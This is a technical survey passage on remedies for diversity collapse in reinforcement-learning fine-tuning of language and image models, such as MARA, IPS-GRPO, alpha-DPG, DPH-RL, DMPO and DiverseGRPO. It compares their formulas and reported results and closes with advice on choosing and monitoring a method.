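GX-Chen and colleagues designed MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation) to make all outputs above a quality threshold τ equally probable in the target distribution. It changes the rewards in each batch before an ordinary training step:

1. Find the acceptable outputs, whose reward is at least τ.
2. Choose the acceptable output with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
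3. Replace the reward of every acceptable output y with R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).
4. Leave all other rewards unchanged, and train with a KL penalty of weight β.

Suppose the reference model gives two acceptable outputs probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01. Both have a reward of 1, all other outputs have a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. The more likely output is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The other output's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × log 9, or about 1.22.

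| | Reference model | Ordinary target | Reward under MARA | Target under MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely output | 9% | 89.96% | 1 | 49.99% |
| Less likely output | 1% | 10.00% | 1.22 | 49.99% |
| All other outputs | 90% | 0.04% | 0 | 0.02% |

The method adds almost no computation, because the KL penalty already requires the reference probabilities. But it discards any difference in reward above the threshold, so a barely acceptable output becomes as likely as an excellent one.

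MARA also changes the role of the KL penalty. For an acceptable output y, the reference probability cancels, so the new reward minus the penalty equals a constant minus β log π(y). The second term acts as an entropy bonus. The reference probability no longer raises the score of the more natural of two acceptable texts, so the threshold alone has to exclude incoherent texts.

The target gives equal probability to each acceptable sequence, not to each idea. If a model can word one acceptable argument in 1,000 ways and another in 10, the first gets 100 times as much probability.

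GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on choosing 1 or 2 at random, a task on which ordinary training had collapsed in all but one run. Many MARA runs ended with a nearly even split and kept the correct format.

They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward model, using an upper percentile of each batch's scores as the threshold. The table compares MARA, under reverse and forward KL penalties, to two standard methods. The separate quality score comes from a second reward model not used in training.

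| Method | Training reward | Separate quality score | Meaning-level diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA did not restore the meaning-level diversity that RL had removed. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose, but with a standard error of about 0.25 on each count, only the forward version has a reasonably clear lead over RLOO. The forward version also had a higher score on a separate quality measure, which suggests that the added variety did not consist of bad answers.

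GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established RL method for drug design. On two tasks, each with two reward thresholds, adding MARA yielded 4% to 12% more unique high-reward molecules for the same number of reward evaluations. Two of the four gains were statistically significant. MARA did not improve broader structural variety, and on one task the number of structurally different groups fell from 67 to 59, so the extra molecules were mostly variations on similar structures.

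### Probability in proportion to reward

A less extreme goal is to produce each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are an earlier way to do this. They treat probability as a flow through partial sequences. The flow into each partial sequence equals the flow out of it, and the flow that reaches a finished sequence equals its reward. If the rewards of all routes through Mill Lane add up to 3 and those of all routes through Station Road add up to 1, the generator produces a route through Mill Lane 75% of the time. Fine-tuning this way usually requires a special training objective and a learned estimate of the total reward over all sequences.

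*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a simpler method, IPS-GRPO, which divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the sampled group:

r̃(o) = r(o) / max(p̂(o), ε)

p̂(o) is the share of the group with outcome o, and ε prevents extreme values. Suppose 12 of 16 samples give answer A and 4 give answer B, and both answers have a reward of 1. Each A then receives 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each B receives 1/0.25 = 4. The group average is 2, so training makes A less likely and B more likely. Once each answer makes up half of the samples, every sample receives 2 and training no longer favors either answer.

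If answer A has a reward of 1 and answer B has a reward of 0.5, the ratio of their probabilities settles at 2:1. Under the ordinary KL-penalized objective with β = 0.1, the ratio would settle at 148:1 if both answers had equal reference probabilities.

The proportional target depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 10 to rewards of 1 and 0.5 would change their ratio from 2:1 to 11:10.5, which is nearly even. The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine a zero point, so a developer who uses a learned reward model has to choose one. The target can also give most of the probability to mediocre outcomes. If 10 outcomes have a reward of 1 and 1,000 have a reward of 0.1, the 10 good ones together get only 9% of the probability.

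The method also needs outcomes that repeat, such as final answers or molecules. Sixteen stories with different wording would each have a frequency of 1/16, so all their rewards would grow by the same factor, which GRPO's normalization would then remove. A developer could group similar texts first, but the result would depend on the grouping.

The paper tested language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with several valid answers. The table gives the percentage of the valid answers that each trained model found. The FlowRL method adapts ideas from GFlowNets to language models.

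| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These are large gains, averaged over five random seeds, but the method is sensitive to its settings. With ε = 0.2 on the causal task, the score was 43.9% for groups of 16, 25.6% for groups of 32 and 42.2% for groups of 64.

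The results for molecules are harder to interpret. On one drug-design task, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 high-reward molecules within 5,000 reward evaluations, while REINVENT found one. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments on a task of the same name, with the same reward threshold, REINVENT found 100 within 1,427 evaluations. REINVENT's settings probably differed between the two papers, and the weaker REINVENT baseline exaggerates IPS-GRPO's advantage.

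The paper goes too far in claiming that collapse is inevitable without this correction, even among equally good outcomes. In the earlier calculation with two correct answers, the ratio of their probabilities stops growing once nearly all outputs are correct, because both answers' advantages are then close to zero.

### Approaching the filtered model from a different direction

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, leave the verifier's rewards alone and change the divergence. Their method, α-DPG, trains toward the filtered model p, which is the reference model restricted to correct outputs. The setting α moves the divergence from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Each output receives the training reward

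min((p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, M)

where M = 10 limits extreme values. An output is valuable if the policy produces it less often than the filtered model would.

Suppose the filtered model gives a common proof 90% probability and a rare proof 10%, while the policy gives them 95% and 2%. At α = 0.25, the rare proof receives 2.34 and the common one −0.04. At α = 0.999, both receive almost zero. An incorrect proof receives −1 in either case. The signal at a high α is therefore nearly the same as an ordinary verifier's, and lowering α adds strong pressure to recover rare correct answers.

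Computing p requires the reference model's success rate on each problem. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate it from the four responses already sampled for training, and a more precise estimate from 128 responses gave no clear advantage. Unlike GRPO without a KL penalty, the method also needs the reference model's probabilities.

α-DPG was tested on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every proof automatically. Training used about 10,000 problems, and the table gives results on 200 others.

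| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a KL penalty solved 11 fewer problems within 256 attempts than the original model. α-DPG with α = 0.25 solved 15 more than GRPO without the penalty, but its pass@1 was 8 points lower. The evidence that α-DPG beats simpler ways of preserving diversity is weaker. It led GRPO with a strong KL penalty by three problems at pass@256 and 1.3 points at pass@1, and a bonus for unlikely proofs gave almost the same results as α-DPG with α = 0.9.

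Small changes in α can also affect the results more than the choice of method does. Raising α from 0.96 to 0.97 lowered pass@256 from 86.0% to 81.5%, a difference of nine problems that is probably mostly noise. The broad trade-off across the range of α is more reliable than the result at any single setting. Kruszewski and colleagues tested only this model and this kind of task.

### Rehearsing what the model already knows

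Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use forward KL to keep a model from forgetting problems it could already solve. In their experiments, models trained with ordinary RL could still answer only about 85% of such problems. Their method, DPH-RL, separates the prompts before training:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the original model.
2. Put prompts that it answers correctly nearly every time in one set, and the rest in an exploration set.
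3. For each prompt in the nearly solved set, draw one more answer. Store it if it is correct, and otherwise drop the prompt or move it to the exploration set.
4. Run ordinary RL on the exploration set with no KL penalty.
5. On the nearly solved set, train the policy to stay close to the original model, using the stored answers and no reward.

The fifth step can use forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. With forward KL, this step amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct answers, because the original model's probabilities are constants. The answers are sampled once, before training, so the original model does not need to stay in memory.

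Li and colleagues report that DPH-RL beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k in math and database-query tasks, with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also report less forgetting on other tasks.

The design protects the range of solvable problems more directly than the variety of answers to one problem. With a single stored answer per prompt, a policy could minimize the forward KL loss by always giving that answer. The exploration prompts have no protection against narrowing. However, Li and colleagues observed several solution styles after forward KL training and only one after reverse KL training, so the rehearsal may have a broader effect than its formula would lead one to expect.

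### Matching shares within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* presents DMPO, which adds a second loss to GRPO. For each group of sampled outputs, it calculates a target share from the rewards and a current share from the policy's probabilities:

- Target share: p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)
- Current share: q_i = exp(φ_i) / Σ_j exp(φ_j)

Here φ_i is the output's average log-probability per token, and α sets how strongly the target favors high rewards. The added loss is the average of (p_i − q_i)². With α = 1, two outputs with rewards of 1 and 0.5 have target shares of 62% and 38%. If their current shares are 69% and 31%, the loss raises the second output's probability relative to the first.

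The paper describes this loss as an approximation to forward KL, but a squared difference, unlike forward KL, treats p and q symmetrically. Because the samples come from the current policy, the loss also cannot restore an answer the policy no longer produces.

Averaging log-probabilities per token also understates how much whole solutions differ in probability. Two 400-token solutions with average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −0.6 have current shares of 52% and 48%, but their full log-probabilities differ by 40 nats, so the first is about 10^17 times as likely as the second. Contrary to the paper's claim, matching the shares therefore does not make the policy sample whole solutions in proportion to their target shares.

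DMPO's results measure the quality of its solutions. The tasks include finding short tours and large groups of connected points, and the score compares each solution with a conventional solver's. The score rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% with DMPO on text versions of the problems, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on image versions. On math tests, average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

Wider exploration during training may lead to better solutions, but better solutions do not show that the final model's outputs are more varied. DMPO's token entropy was lower than GRPO's. Without the GRPO loss, the matching loss scored 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO alone. DMPO is a reasonable way to look for better solutions, but there is little evidence that it keeps solutions diverse.

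### Rewarding rare images within a batch

Liu and colleagues' DiverseGRPO rewards an image for belonging to a small group. For each caption, it samples N images, measures how different each pair looks, and divides the images into clusters. The reward is

quality + β · √(N/n_k)

where n_k is the number of images in the cluster and β, here the weight of the bonus, is 0.7. In a batch of 16, an image in a cluster of 12 gets a bonus of 0.81, and one in a cluster of 4 gets 1.4.

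The method also limits drift from the reference model early in image generation. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, the first third of the noise-removal steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. They penalize drift only during the first four steps, after which the model mostly refines details.

In three combinations of image generator and reward model, the average visual difference between images rose from 0.128 to 0.152, from 0.138 to 0.158, and from 0.163 to 0.185. Several separate quality scores also rose slightly. Diversity still fell during training, but more slowly.

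The comparison model had no KL penalty, because Liu and colleagues found that the penalty slowed the improvement in quality too much. The results therefore don't show how much diversity an ordinary penalty would have preserved. The clustering also adds computation, because it compares every pair of images in each batch.

### Changing the data or stopping sooner

Keeping the supervised loss during RL, as TrajGPT-R does, penalizes a policy for dropping choices that appear in the recorded data. This adds one loss calculation per step and doesn't require a measure of diversity. But it can preserve only the variety in the dataset, which may already be narrow, as it was for Olmo 3's Think model.

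A developer can also take variety from the pretrained model. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) samples answers from both a pretrained model and its instruction-following version. The instruction-following model rewrites the pretrained model's answers, and a filter checks safety and quality. The answers that pass supply preference pairs for DPO. This requires many samples and rewrites, but only once, before training.

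Two other methods start earlier, with pretraining. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* describes pretraining on documents with added labels about their meaning, then preserving the spread of those labels during later training. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues pretraining on creative writing before using RL to encourage variety. It then applies only part of the weight change from the extra pretraining, so that the model still follows instructions. Both methods are practical only for developers who can run more pretraining.

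Stopping RL sooner is the remedy for lost diversity that takes the least computation. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it would have avoided about half of the loss in pass@256 while barely lowering pass@1. It helps only when quality stops improving before diversity stops falling, and it cannot restore diversity that the model lost before RL.

### Is forward KL enough?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that switching to forward KL does not by itself prevent collapse, which seems to contradict α-DPG and DPH-RL. Much of the apparent conflict comes from using the same name for three different objectives:

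| Method | What forward KL compares | Role of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL penalty (GX-Chen and colleagues) | The reference model and the policy | Added to the objective |
| α-DPG with α near 0 | The filtered model and the policy | Defines the filtered model |
| DPH-RL | The reference model and the policy, on nearly solved prompts | None on those prompts |

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that adding a forward KL penalty to a reward does not give the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. In their experiments, neither the forward nor the reverse penalty preserved diversity without MARA. These results are good evidence against simply swapping one penalty for the other. They do not apply to α-DPG, which minimizes the divergence to a fixed target directly, or to the rehearsal part of DPH-RL, which has no reward.

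Researchers disagree about why diversity falls. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the drop to the divergence and consider the filtered model a good target, while GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the target. The disagreement is partly about goals. In the MARA example, the filtered model keeps the 9:1 ratio between the two acceptable outputs, but GX-Chen and colleagues want 1:1.

The Lean results also show that the choice of divergence matters in practice. The runs with α = 0.25 and α = 0.999 had the same target, but one solved 14 more problems within 256 attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of the divergence makes no difference, assuming that the model can match its target and that training achieves this match. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training to find out which assumption fails.

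Li and colleagues' claim that a reverse KL penalty speeds up the loss of diversity conflicts with the Lean results, where a strong KL penalty raised GRPO's pass@256 from 81.0% to 87.0%. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference, since Yue and colleagues found that a very weak one lowered pass@128. The implementation may matter too, since GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may reduce forward KL by accident, which Shah and colleagues traced to the K3 estimator in the loss. Any comparison of forward and reverse KL should therefore state which estimator it used and where.

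According to *SAGE* (2026), removing the KL penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model, or replacing it with another divergence, can raise pass@k but often makes training unstable or lowers pass@1.

### Variety that the scores miss

A method can raise a diversity score without making outputs more varied in ways readers care about. The ICML 2026 workshop paper *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined two features of stories, the emotional arc and the type of opening. Diversity in both still collapsed in models whose training was designed to preserve it. The paper's preliminary explanation is that preference data implicitly favor certain patterns, and that training exploits and amplifies this bias.

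This result is a reason for caution about the evidence for most of the remedies above. Word-level and meaning-level diversity scores don't directly measure whether every story follows the same plot, such as beginning with a character waking up and ending in reconciliation. A bonus based on such a score can encourage only the differences that the score detects. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) also finds that training after pretraining narrows the range of themes, emotions and styles in fiction.

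### Boosting the reward model's mistakes

Rewarding unlikely high-scoring outputs probably also rewards the reward model's mistakes. None of the experiments above isolated this effect, but it follows from the formulas. Suppose the reference model produces a good answer with probability 0.01 and a meaningless text with probability 10^−8, and the reward model mistakenly gives the meaningless text the same acceptable score as the good answer. The ordinary target keeps the good answer a million times as likely, while MARA's target makes the two equally likely. There may also be far more meaningless texts than good answers.

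IPS-GRPO and DiverseGRPO carry a similar risk. A distorted image may form its own cluster because it looks unlike the others, and then receive a large bonus. The IPS-GRPO paper warns that greater diversity can preserve undesirable outputs if the reward does not penalize them.

The risk is much smaller with a reliable verifier. With a learned reward model, a developer can limit MARA's bonus to some maximum c, which corrects probability ratios by a factor of at most exp(c/β). With c = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 20. This is enough to equalize a pair with a 9:1 probability ratio, while the meaningless text remains about 50,000 times less likely than the good answer. A developer can also turn the learned score into a pass-or-fail check and use α-DPG, which preserves the reference model's higher probability for natural text. Neither precaution has been tested.

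### Choosing a remedy and monitoring it

The right choice depends on how people will use the outputs.

| Need | Reasonable first choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One good answer | Ordinary RL, stopped when held-out quality levels off | Extra attempts add less |
| Many attempts, with a verifier to find a correct one | A strong KL penalty, then α-DPG with a low α | Lower accuracy on one attempt |
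| Many distinct results that software can count, such as molecules | IPS-GRPO with a nonnegative reward | Careful choice of group size, ε and the zero point |
| Variety for its own sake | A request for several answers, as in verbalized sampling, then MARA with a strict threshold | Human checks of quality and structure |

If users can make several attempts at each problem, the developer should choose the model with the best pass@k, where k is the number of attempts they can make. On Lean, GRPO was much better than the original model with one attempt, but the original model was better with 16.

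During training, a developer should log:

- **Held-out quality.** Apply the same stopping rule as in ordinary training.
- **pass@1 and pass@k.** Set k to the planned number of attempts, and use the same problems at every checkpoint.
- **Diversity among acceptable outputs.** Measure it separately for each prompt.
- **One feature that users care about.** For stories this could be the type of ending, and for routes the choice of river crossing. Count how often each type occurs.
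- **The outputs with the largest diversity bonuses.** Have a person or a trusted verifier check about 50 of them at each evaluation. If their quality falls while the average reward rises, reduce the bonus or stop.
- **The share of rewards that reach a limit.** In IPS-GRPO this is ε, and in α-DPG it is M. If many rewards reach the limit, the method is no longer applying the correction that its formula describes.
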